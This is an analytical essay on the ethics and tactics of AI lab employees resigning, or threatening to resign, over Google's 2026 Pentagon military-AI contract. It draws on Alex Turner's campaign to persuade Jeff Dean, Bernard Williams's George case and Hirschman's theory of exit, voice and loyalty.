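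Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, applied a slightly different standard in his response to Turner's essay. He would have accepted hearing that Pichai had overruled Hassabis, although he thought it would show that Hassabis's strategy of steering Google was failing. He would not excuse pretending that nothing had happened. He also worried about whom readers would blame. Dean had gone further in public than almost anyone else at Google, but readers who judge people by broken promises would judge him more harshly than colleagues who promised nothing and did nothing.

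By early August Dean had left Google to start a company with other senior researchers. Turner added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, though he conceded that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon deal. According to the news report Turner quotes, the group wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. If the duty is simply not to take part, Turner is right that Dean's motive makes no difference.

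### George's job offer

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist with a new doctorate who cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the family depends on his wife's job, which strains them all. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague is not keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. If George says no, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

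A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, seems bound to tell George to take the job. His family will be better off, the weapons will arrive later, and the only thing against it is George's distress. Williams thought this was the wrong answer and objected even more to the reasoning behind it. That reasoning makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. George has built his life around convictions that include his opposition to these weapons, yet he must set that opposition aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between what people do and what they care about most deeply, rather than honesty.

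George's case is good evidence that "someone worse will do it" does not settle the matter, but it does not show that George must refuse. Williams allowed that consequences can outweigh integrity. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. So integrity gives George a strong reason to turn the job down, and perhaps a right to. Turner needs a stronger argument, because he thinks signatories who stay and say nothing are doing something wrong. The pledge strengthens his argument because Dean and Hassabis had told the public what they would do, while George had only his convictions.

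Some consequentialists accept the verdict Williams rejects, that George should take the job and do it slowly. They say that refusing in order to avoid personal involvement, when more people may die as a result, is closer to self-indulgence than to integrity. Others reply that the older colleague has calculated too hastily. In practice, nobody knows for certain who will take the job, enough refusals can leave a laboratory short of chemists, and a society gains a lot from people who reliably keep their word. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a consequentialist may do best by cultivating firm commitments, even knowing that they will sometimes produce a worse result than calculation would.

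AI companies make the colleague's argument about themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September 2026. He was writing about labs in general, not about Turner or the Pentagon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. This puts the company in George's position, except that George was supposed to slow the work down. If the reluctant participant goes as fast as the zealous one, the excuse for taking part is much weaker. Every company in the race can also make the same argument about its rivals.

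Dean and Hassabis fit the example badly for a similar reason. George does good by being less effective than the man who would replace him, while they were valuable to Google because they were exceptionally good at improving its AI. Their staying presumably gives the Pentagon a more capable model sooner. A consequentialist who defends their staying has to rely on whatever influence they had over safety or contracts. Google lost safety work when Turner left, and his departure probably delayed no weapon, so on results alone there was a better case for Turner staying than for Dean staying.

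### Staff who signed nothing

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner's attention "rests on those with stated ethical commitments" rather than on ordinary engineers. He means people like Stuart Russell, who have made opposition to autonomous weapons a large part of their public identity. He does not ask every Google employee to quit. He agrees that people need not speak out on every issue, and he says nobody deserves harsh criticism just for ignoring his recommendations.

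DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, but it is hard to see how that binds everyone who works there, because the people who run a company, not its junior researchers, decide whether it keeps its promises. Someone who joined DeepMind partly because of the pledge has more grounds for complaint than obligation.

That leaves complicity, the responsibility people bear for helping others do wrong, which they can't escape by declining to sign things. It depends on how much a person contributes and how much they know. At a company as large as Google, almost nobody's contribution makes a detectable difference to what the Pentagon can do. The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued against accepting this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his story, 100 bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, after some moral doubts, each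 bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls, so that no bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. If Gemini ends up choosing targets, a great many engineers will each have made a similarly small contribution to the harm.

Still, some contributions are more direct than others. An engineer who loosens a filter at the Pentagon's request is helping with whatever the filter used to block. An alignment researcher is trying to make the model less dangerous to everyone, although a more reliable model is also more useful to an army. René Mayrhofer, the only other person Turner knew to have left over the deal, was a director of platform security for Android, Google's phone software, which has even less to do with targeting. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass". That is a good reason to quit, but it would be odd to say that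 everyone on the Android team had a duty to follow him. For most people who signed nothing, the duty probably includes refusing particular tasks but not resigning. One LessWrong reader asked Turner about going on strike, which would also let staff withdraw their work without giving up their jobs. Turner had already dismissed strikes as ineffective, guessing that Google's executives had hardened the company against familiar tactics.

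The computer scientist and author Cal Newport takes a much stricter view of lab employees. He was reacting to Coxon's resignation and to the colleagues who supported him, not to Turner. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport accuses such employees of announcing that they are building a weapon of mass destruction and have "no interest in stopping".

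That last phrase is unfair to them. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, had explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which is not the same as having no interest in stopping. Newport himself doubts that AI agents based on language models can become superintelligent, so his complaint is about how people should behave given what they believe. He has a point. Someone who thinks their employer's product has a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody owes other people an explanation of why they still go to work, even if they never signed a pledge. Hubinger can answer that his job is to reduce that chance. An Anthropic engineer who shares his estimate and spends the day making the model more powerful would find it harder to give an explanation.

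### Being believed

The argument that resigning publicly is effective usually starts with what the person gives up. Outsiders have a particular reason to discount frightening statements from AI companies, because a claim that a product might end the world also advertises its power. A person who gives up something valuable to issue the warning is harder to dismiss. A commenter on Turner's essay said that one of the most important things he had learned in life was to notice when people incur "zero cost for their signaling of moral principle".

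Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He gave up a lot, because Anthropic was then preparing a stock market listing at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he was not promoting that investment, since he had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested.

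The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what it would do under pressure to race. That worry is a forecast, and sincere people can make bad forecasts. The sacrifice also rules out only some motives. Someone might give up unvested shares in the hope of becoming a well-known campaigner, though nothing suggests that Coxon did.

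Wide attention also doesn't show that Coxon's sacrifice persuaded people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with the 6.1 million views of Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", got roughly one million views in two days. Leike was far more senior than Coxon, and Sharma had left Anthropic seven months before Coxon did.

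Lichtenberg mostly credits timing. American opinion turned against new data centres in February and March, around the time Sharma left, and by September Coxon had an audience that already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Sharma. Researchers who resign in public can choose what to give up, but they have little control over whether people will listen at the time.

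Personal sacrifice matters less to the credibility of Turner's complaint than to that of Coxon's. Nobody suspects Turner of promoting Gemini when he calls a Pentagon contract shameful, and readers can compare what he says about its terms with press reports. His sacrifice lends more support to claims they cannot check, such as his descriptions of private conversations, because it makes it less likely that he stood to gain by slanting them.

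### Freedom to speak

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the technology's risks without considering how it would affect the company. When an interviewer asked him in April 2025 about Turner's subject, Google's abandonment of its promise on military AI, he said he was "very disappointed" and speculated that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons. An employee with the same view would have had to consider how a manager would react before saying so.

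Yet some employees speak openly while keeping their jobs. Hubinger and Marks both publicly confirmed Coxon's main claims while working at Anthropic, and Lichtenberg adds a third safety researcher there, Joe Benton, who called his account "broadly accurate". Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Turner attacked Google's contract on X six weeks before he left. If people can say such things without losing their jobs, resigning to gain freedom of speech seems to mean giving up a lot for something they already have.

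The comparison makes the labs look somewhat better than they deserve. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were agreeing with someone who had already spoken out, on a subject their own company's leaders discuss openly. An employee would need more nerve to attack a particular customer or a deal that management had just signed. Coxon's departure may also have given the three an occasion to speak that they would otherwise have lacked, in which case part of the benefit of his leaving went to people who stayed.

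Resigning does not lift the duty of confidentiality, though. Turner says that his restraint about private conversations forced him to cut material that would have supported his case. A former employee can share opinions much more freely than facts. Nor does freedom to speak guarantee that anyone will use it when it matters. Turner complains that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a 2025 international call for AI red lines that specifically named autonomous weapons, then "stayed publicly silent" when the US government put such limits under pressure. Turner had hoped to reach Hinton through Russell or Bengio, so he is in no position to explain their silence. But neither man worked for a frontier lab, so it was not an employer that held them back.

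### Recruitment

Mowshowitz expects Google's broken promises to make it harder for DeepMind to attract, motivate and keep the best researchers. He thinks Google is already losing to OpenAI and Anthropic despite its many advantages, largely because it fails to recruit, retain and make good use of such people. A public resignation would add to the damage by telling candidates about the broken promises. One young computer engineer commented under Turner's essay that working at DeepMind had been a long-standing dream, "till now".

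The contract was only part of DeepMind's bad summer. Three current employees and one former employee told Fortune (2026) that tensions had been building for some time. Fortune reported that delayed models, the departure of prominent staff and the public fight over defence contracts had left insiders wondering whether Google had lost its way in the AI race. Outsiders cannot separate these causes, which may reinforce each other. OpenAI's experience is also evidence against the contract having had a large effect. OpenAI signed a classified deal with the Pentagon two months before Google did, and by Mowshowitz's own account it is beating Google.

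Turner himself thinks that only a few stars are hard to replace. If he is right, Google can lose plenty of idealistic applicants without much trouble, and a resignation would hurt it only by deterring someone of Jeff Dean's calibre. Even if the effect were large, it isn't clear that safety would benefit. The candidates who stayed away would be the ones who care most about military use, so over years of hiring DeepMind would fill up with people who care less, just as a researcher who resigns may be replaced by someone who cares less. Many of those who stayed away would join another frontier lab, which might then sign a similar contract.

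### The next promise

Turner's remaining argument about the effects of resigning concerns people who stay. A pledge influences others only if they believe the signer will act on it. Turner writes that someone who promises never to support autonomous weapons, then stays while their company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants such weapons, teaches every counterparty that "these safety people will not act, even at their own brightest line". Counterparties then take that person's next commitment less seriously, and eventually they disregard such commitments altogether.

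This is ordinary reasoning about reputation, and it gives a resignation a point even when it won't reverse the decision. Google will not cancel the contract because a signatory resigns. But the next time its managers consider a deal that senior staff have sworn to resist, they will remember what those staff did last time. This reasoning also weakens the case for saving influence for a bigger decision. If Turner is right that the Pentagon deal was the clearest red line Gemini will ever face, people who let it pass will have less influence over later decisions.

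But this argument applies only to promises people have made. A researcher who made no promise loses no credibility by staying, and a cautious one might decide it is safest never to sign a pledge, which would leave the field with fewer public commitments.

People who resign on principle earn a reputation for meaning what they say, but they can no longer use it inside the company. It helps the colleagues who stay only if management sees them as the same sort of people. Management could just as easily decide that everyone willing to resign has gone and that it can ignore the rest. A single departure probably encourages that view, while several close together would suggest that more are coming. Management learns almost nothing about the pledge from a departure explained by other plans, like Dean's. A signatory who leaves because of the pledge therefore has a good practical reason to say so in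 public.

### What leaving cost

Turner left without another job and was still unemployed when he published his essay. He says that employees who leave a top AI lab often go to a competitor, usually for a huge bonus. He approached no other lab and declined outreach from OpenAI's safety team. In the shorter version, he writes that the decision was not hard, because once Google signed he could not do any more work: "My brain said 'no.'" *Why I left Google DeepMind* compares his next visit to the office with going back to an old high school that had once been the centre of his hopes but where he no longer belonged.

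Turner acknowledges that the contract was not his only consideration. In February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, he began to think that he should perhaps leave and might do better safety work elsewhere. He thinks he would have stayed a few more months without the deal, so the contract may have affected when and how he left more than whether he left. His exit was therefore a slightly less pure example of sacrifice than some of his admirers suggest, though he still gave up a salary with nothing to replace it.

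Many of his colleagues could not have done the same. One LessWrong commenter suggested that Turner should visibly join a major AI safety organisation that would fund his next project or at least cover his expenses. The suggestion was meant more for people with smaller savings than for Turner, and the commenter argued that staff who stay and fight inside the labs would be bolder if they knew a community would support them if they left. Another reader worried that Google's practice of paying DeepMind staff partly in its own shares would have the opposite effect. When Turner started there, this reader had offered to "precommit to considering you a massive jerk" if he ever did anything selfish for the sake of the stock.

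Financial support for people who resign can weaken the argument from cost. If safety organisations reliably support everyone who resigns, resigning proves less, and a company could tell reporters that an advocacy group had paid for the criticism. The argument from duty is unaffected, since people who ought to refuse a piece of work have no obligation to suffer for refusing it. A modest fund might satisfy both arguments. Coxon's warning carried weight because he gave up shares in one of the most valuable companies in the world, and a grant covering a year of rent and groceries would not have changed that. The same grant would matter much more to someone in George's position, with small children and no other offers.

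## Turner's plan to have a senior scientist threaten to leave

Unlike a resignation, a threat to leave can work without anyone quitting. An employee tells the company they will quit if it makes a particular decision, and the company decides it would rather keep them. Turner spent much of February and March 2026 trying to get a senior scientist to make such a threat. He never meant to make it himself, because he thought Google could easily do without him.

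### Choosing Jeff Dean

Turner's campaign started with immigration enforcement. In January, federal agents shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies responsible. He wanted Google to stop and looked for the method most likely to succeed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Google had already ignored a large petition, and that he expected it to ignore strikes, sit-ins and even the loss of 100 research engineers. But he thought that talent in AI was "top-heavy", with a few people who are hard to replace driving each team. He saw Pichai as a businessman who would not be persuaded by a speech about ethics but might change his mind if those few people were ready to leave. At first Turner thought he would need about ten of them, but then he remembered Jeff Dean's posts criticising immigration raids and decided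 that one might be enough.

Dean had joined Google as its 30th employee and was by then its chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. He had publicly called the killing of Pretti "absolutely shameful". Turner thought losing Dean would be a disaster for Google. He wondered why Google had these contracts at all if Dean cared so much and had so much power. He supposed this was partly because even a chief scientist cannot keep getting his way by threatening to quit.

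Turner wrote to Dean in February without waiting for an introduction. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Turner emailed all three, and none replied. He then asked Dean to lunch, offering to drive to Google's headquarters in Mountain View at any time, and Dean agreed to a date a few weeks off. In the meantime the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner's main aim became stopping Google from accepting "all lawful use" terms.

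### Preparing for the lunch

Turner reasoned that Dean had "in a sense" already agreed to quit if Google signed such a deal, because Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and had recently reaffirmed it on X. Dean would only have to tell Pichai so before the signing instead of after it.

People find it hard to defy a powerful institution alone, so Turner looked for others to support Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to fight the deal. Several senior Google employees also privately signalled to Turner that if Dean took a firm line with Pichai, they would too. Turner does not name them, and nobody else has confirmed this part of his account.

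Dean would also need a specific demand. Turner imagined Dean telling Pichai that he would have to leave Google if it signed the deal, and adding, "Help me stay." Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him. If Dean could say only that Google shouldn't sign a bad deal, Pichai could sign one that merely looked better. Turner wrote the Framework, his 25-page proposal of contract limits and oversight, to give Dean a precise answer. He included some minor provisions that Dean could give up in negotiations.

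Turner read no more than one article about Dean before approaching him, because he feared he would subconsciously tailor his arguments to Dean's psychology.

### What happened, and what Turner infers

They met on 17 March. Turner brought the Framework but was ready to drop it if Dean, who had more experience and knew more about the negotiations, had a better plan. He proposed that Dean head the review body described in the Framework, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner will not discuss the rest of the conversation. He writes that he asked Dean to use his leverage and wanted him to threaten to leave, but he does not say whether he explicitly asked Dean to make that threat.

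Turner does not know what Dean then said to Pichai. In public, Dean posted on X and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google signed the contract, the reported terms do not bind the Pentagon to anything, and Dean was still at Google when the essay came out in July. Turner infers from this that Dean never made the threat. In his shorter account, he says he is "comfortable guessing" this because a threat from Dean should have left at least some binding provisions in the contract.

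Turner's guess that Dean never threatened to resign is reasonable, but it depends on the theory he was trying out, that such a threat would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who hadn't seen the contract put the chance that Dean had threatened to resign at 30%, and the chance that Google would get binding terms without a threat at 5%. If a threat would have produced binding terms 80% of the time, learning that the contract lacks them lowers the 30% to about 8%. If a threat would have worked only 30% of the time, the 30% falls only to 24%. So Turner can be confident that Dean made no threat only if he is also confident that a threat would have worked. Someone who thinks Pichai feared the Trump administration more than losing Dean should be much less sure. Dean might have threatened to leave and been refused, or given a vaguer warning that Pichai ignored.

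Readers of the essay have tended to drop Turner's hedge. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz relies on Turner's account but states as fact that Dean "failed to use his full leverage". Dean has not said publicly what happened between him and Pichai.

### What a threat is worth

Turner describes the point of his whole campaign as "stacking up enough cost to outweigh the benefits" that Pichai saw in signing. He gives no formula, but for a threat to leave, his reasoning comes to this:

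p × L > C

Here p is the company's estimate of the chance that the person will leave, L is what the company loses if they do, and C is what it costs the company to refuse the contract. The threat works when the left side is larger. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that refusing the contract costs Google $2 billion.

| Who threatens to leave | p | L | p × L | Enough to outweigh $2 billion? |
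|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief scientist | 40% | $10 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| One ordinary researcher | 90% | $5 million | $4.5 million | No |
| 100 ordinary researchers | 90% | $500 million | $450 million | No |

The ordinary researcher is more than twice as likely to mean the threat, but on these numbers it would take 445 such researchers to make Google give in. The chief scientist needs only to persuade Pichai that there is more than a 20% chance he will leave. The table slightly understates the effect of large groups, since losing 100 people at once, especially from one team, could do more than 100 times the damage of losing one. But the gap is so wide that Turner's preference for a single senior scientist makes sense.

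The cost of refusing is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Google's existing Pentagon contract was worth $200 million, a small sum for a company of its size. Turner thought Pichai's main gain from signing was safety from retaliation. In a March memo to senior colleagues, he pointed to Google's exposure in monopoly cases and its large share of government contracts. If Pichai put the cost of angering the administration at $5 billion instead of $2 billion, the chief scientist would have to convince him that a departure was more likely than not. At $12 billion, even a certain departure would not be enough to make him refuse.

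Google seems to put an enormous value on its best people. In 2024 it brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to co-found the chatbot company Character.ai, in a deal that included a reported $2.7 billion payment to license the company's technology (Fortune, 2026). The money bought more than Shazeer's services, and he has since left again. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, also fell roughly 5% in August when Dean's exit for a start-up became public (Fortune, 2026). But Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind the same day, and three other prominent researchers left with Dean, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to him. Google also softened its loss, since it will be a founding investor in the start-up and collaborate with it on research, according to Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. A scientist who resigned in protest might not offer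 Google such benefits after leaving.

The formula should use the amount by which signing the contract raises the chance that the scientist leaves, because Google gains nothing by giving in if he leaves anyway. Suppose Pichai thinks there is a 40% chance that the chief scientist will leave if Google signs and a 25% chance that he will leave if it doesn't. Refusing the contract then saves 15% of $10 billion, or $1.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion that refusing costs. A scientist who is already thinking about a start-up therefore has less leverage than one who otherwise has every reason to stay. Pichai would also have to consider what other senior scientists would demand after seeing a threat succeed, which adds to the cost of giving in.

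Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the Framework, but his plan did not require the Pentagon to agree. Google could then have declined the contract, and Turner thought Dean was valuable enough to make Pichai decline it.

### Why Turner distrusted large coalitions

Turner wanted a plan that depended on one senior scientist, even though several should have more leverage. He preferred this because he guessed that Pichai was good at defusing pressure from employees, and a group gives a skilled manager more ways to do that.

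If five senior scientists were each willing to resign only alongside at least three of the others, Pichai could keep all five by persuading two to stay with retention bonuses. At $15 million each, the figure that Turner uses, the bonuses would cost Google $30 million. The remaining three could each count on only two others to leave, so they would stay without a bonus. One bonus would not be enough, because the other four could each still count on three colleagues.

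Google might not have to give up anything. People in such a group don't know how committed the others are, and Turner points out that they also doubt their own departure would change anything. If each of the five thinks every colleague has an even chance of leaving, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of the other four will leave is only 31%. A cautious person would stay at those odds, and each person who stays makes it less likely that enough of the others will leave.

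A person who will leave whatever anyone else does is immune to this, and Turner hoped Dean would be such a person. Dean was also hard to buy off, since he was already rich and any technology company would have hired him. The senior colleagues in the background had each promised to follow Dean regardless of what the others did, so losing one of them would not have released the rest. But the plan would fail if Dean said no, and Turner had nobody comparable to ask. After the lunch he took the Framework to Hassabis, but he never expected Hassabis to quit over the contract, so he was asking for a favour with no threat behind it.

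Large coalitions sometimes win. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he came back. He returned as chief executive within days. But Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so they would have risked little by leaving, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. They also knew what their colleagues would do, because almost everyone had signed. By contrast, the Google staff who opposed the Pentagon contract were a small minority of the workforce, no employer had offered to hire them all, and their cause was likely to cost them money.

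### Complaining and leaving

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how complaints and departures interact. Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Managers can learn from exit that something is wrong, and from voice they can also learn what it is. Hirschman thought that voice works better when exit is possible, because managers pay more attention to a complaint from someone who might leave. But if exit is too easy, people don't bother to complain.

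Loyalty decides whether a member leaves or complains. Loyal people do much of the complaining because they put off leaving and try everything else first. Their threats to leave are also the most useful to managers, who can keep a loyal person by fixing the problem but may lose an indifferent one anyway. Turner imagined Dean saying "Help me stay", which is a loyal person's threat. But managers may not believe such a threat. After 27 years at Google, Dean would have found it painful to leave, and Pichai knew that.

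Political scientists have since turned the idea into formal models. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents one version, in which citizens can influence a government when they have a credible option of leaving and the government depends on them. These conditions correspond to p and L in the inequality. If both hold and the government knows it, it will not adopt the offending policy in the first place. This suggests an answer to Turner's puzzle about why Google had such contracts when Dean was so powerful. Pichai had presumably noticed the pledge and the posts, but he negotiated with the Pentagon anyway. Either he thought Dean would stay, or he thought Google could cope without him. An explicit threat would have helped only in the first case, by changing Pichai's mind about what Dean would do. Pichai might well have discounted an eight-year-old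 pledge, so Turner's plan had a real chance, but a smaller one than Dean's reputation inside Google suggested.

Hirschman also explained how an organisation can lose its critics, using the example of a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality are the first to notice the decline and move their children to private schools. They would also have complained most effectively, so the school loses its best critics just when it needs them. If its funding does not depend on keeping those families, the head may even be glad to receive fewer complaints.

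A frontier lab may be in a similar position. In August, current and former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that rivals such as Meta and Microsoft were poaching staff with cash-heavy offers, and that colleagues were also drawn to shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had yet gone public. A researcher who dislikes a Pentagon contract can therefore take a better-paid job elsewhere instead of spending months arguing against it. Such offers make a threat to leave more believable, but they also make the researcher more likely to leave before using one. If the people who object most keep leaving quietly, management will hear fewer objections to the next contract and may conclude that staff have come to accept such work.

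Departures do not always have this effect. Hirschman later wrote about East Germany, where the mass departures of 1989 led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Those departures were visible to everyone, though, and a researcher who quietly leaves for a better-paid job at a competitor gives colleagues nothing to organize around.

Hirschman also reconsidered how burdensome exit and voice are. In the book he had treated exit as generally no burden, except for loyal members, and voice as a burden because complaining takes time and effort. The American protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970 reminded him that people sometimes value protest for its own sake. Turner's campaign fits the revised view better. He spent his holiday writing contract language he expected no credit for, and he says anger over Pretti's death drove him to it. A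 company could misjudge someone like Turner if it assumes its critics will tire of complaining.

### Who can use such a threat, and how often

A threat to leave is hard to use twice. If it succeeds, managers may come to see the person as a liability and prepare to do without them. If it fails, the person has to leave or lose credibility. Dean's departure would have removed the only Google executive who had publicly opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. If he had been bluffing and stayed, Pichai would have had good reason to ignore the next threat from anyone who had signed the pledge.

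Hirschman described an opposite danger for insiders who never threaten to resign. Several officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration had doubts about the Vietnam War, and their colleagues let them voice those doubts on the understanding that they would remain part of the team. Johnson used to greet one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The sceptics felt they had done their duty, their colleagues felt they had heard both sides, and everyone could predict what the sceptics would say. Hirschman thought the sceptics had given up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest, by accepting that role. Dean's public opposition to autonomous weapons may have become just as familiar at Google.

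The most serious limit is that hardly anyone can make a threat that matters. Losing Dean would have hurt Google because he was central to making Gemini more capable. The world's best researcher at detecting deception in AI models could leave without the company losing a customer or delaying a product. A company in a hurry might even find it easier to work without them. Anyone who wanted Dean's kind of leverage would therefore have to spend years becoming indispensable to the technology they worried about. Along the way, most would form the attachments that Turner blames for weakening insiders who have a say in decisions.

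A researcher of ordinary rank can do what Turner did and find the person with leverage, then make it easier for them to use it. Dean had no particular reason to see Turner, but gave him an hour after Turner simply sent him a message. Turner says he expected the plan to fail and tried it because the possible benefit was so large. On the invented numbers above, even if the lunch raised the chance of a successful threat by Dean by only one percentage point, it was a far better use of Turner's influence than threatening to resign himself.

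## What pressure from inside Google achieved

The lunch with Dean was part of a campaign that ran from late January 2026 until Google signed on 27 April. The campaign also included emails, internal posts, petitions, a court brief, and a draft contract for the head of DeepMind. It was a hard test of whether staying gives employees influence, because they wanted Google to turn down a government that had just tried to ruin a competitor.

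### Emails and petitions

The campaign began with Google's sales to the Department of Homeland Security, which runs immigration enforcement. By 6 February more than 900 employees had signed a petition asking Google to end these sales, according to Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). Google declined to comment. A week later more than 1,200 had signed, and an organiser complained that management had not acknowledged the petition. According to BITM's *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*, employees said Google was removing critical posts from its company-wide forum and warning the people who wrote them.

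Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian also did not answer the emails Turner sent them that month. He had written that he did not object to Google working for lawful administrations of either party, but that it should immediately stop supplying Homeland Security, including through other contractors. Chief executives get many emails, so their silence towards one research scientist means little, but a petition with 1,200 names is harder to overlook.

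On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that the industry should "stand strong with Anthropic". The message received about 125 hearts. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and wrote to them privately about a petition to Dean. About 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed it within a day or two. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* gives the New York Times' lower count of more than 100, perhaps because the newspaper reported while people were still signing.

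The signatories asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that allowed surveillance of American citizens, or autonomous weapons without human oversight. Many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but they put this in a footnote and left it out of the demand to improve their chances. Turner regrets conceding this before any negotiation had started. The concession also gained them nothing, since the contract Google signed does not bind the Pentagon to protect Americans either.

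In a separate open letter, Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to hold the same red lines as Anthropic. More than 160 Google employees and 40 from OpenAI had signed by the evening of 26 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The total later approached 900. About 800 of those worked at Google, or about 0.4% of the nearly 200,000 people employed by its parent company, Alphabet.

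Managers mainly tried to reassure Turner. Throughout March, he writes, senior people told him that the leadership cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would. Among other evidence, he cited Google's decision to hand a student protester's information to immigration authorities when it did not have to. He had also read that Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of them.

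Turner's forecast was right, which complicates the case for staying. The senior managers knew more about the company than he did, but they either made a worse forecast or reassured him with something they did not believe. An employee who trusted them would have seen no need to apply pressure. Turner does not name the managers, so readers cannot ask them which it was.

### The court brief

On 9 March Anthropic sued the Pentagon for labelling it a supply chain risk. Within hours, more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their view of a case. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy put the brief together. Eighteen of the signatories worked at DeepMind. Turner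 says he was responsible for eight of those signatures, and that he was the one who approached Dean.

The signatories spoke only for themselves, as another signatory, Irpan (2026), stressed in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. Turner wanted Google to file its own brief. He sent its lawyers several memos arguing that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could make the same threat in every later negotiation with Google. Google did not file a brief, but Microsoft (2026) filed one as a company, supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order.

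Microsoft sided with Anthropic in court, and on 1 May the Pentagon still named it as one of its eight suppliers for classified networks. That weakens one excuse for Google's silence, because a large contractor could evidently support Anthropic and keep the department's business. Google may have had more to fear from the administration, but neither company could have been sure of the outcome in March.

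It is hard to say whether the employees' brief helped Anthropic. A judge later called the label illegal retaliation, but she had many other arguments to consider. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) report that former military officials and others weighed in before the first hearing.

The brief produced the campaign's one reported effect on the Pentagon. On 18 March the New York Times reported that some officials there were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the discussions traced this to 2018, when Google dropped a military contract after staff protests. A former official said the Google signatures on the brief added to the concern, and that some in the administration worried Google might sign a deal and then back out. Turner believes he contributed to this hesitation, because he recruited nearly half of the DeepMind signatories and approached the most famous one.

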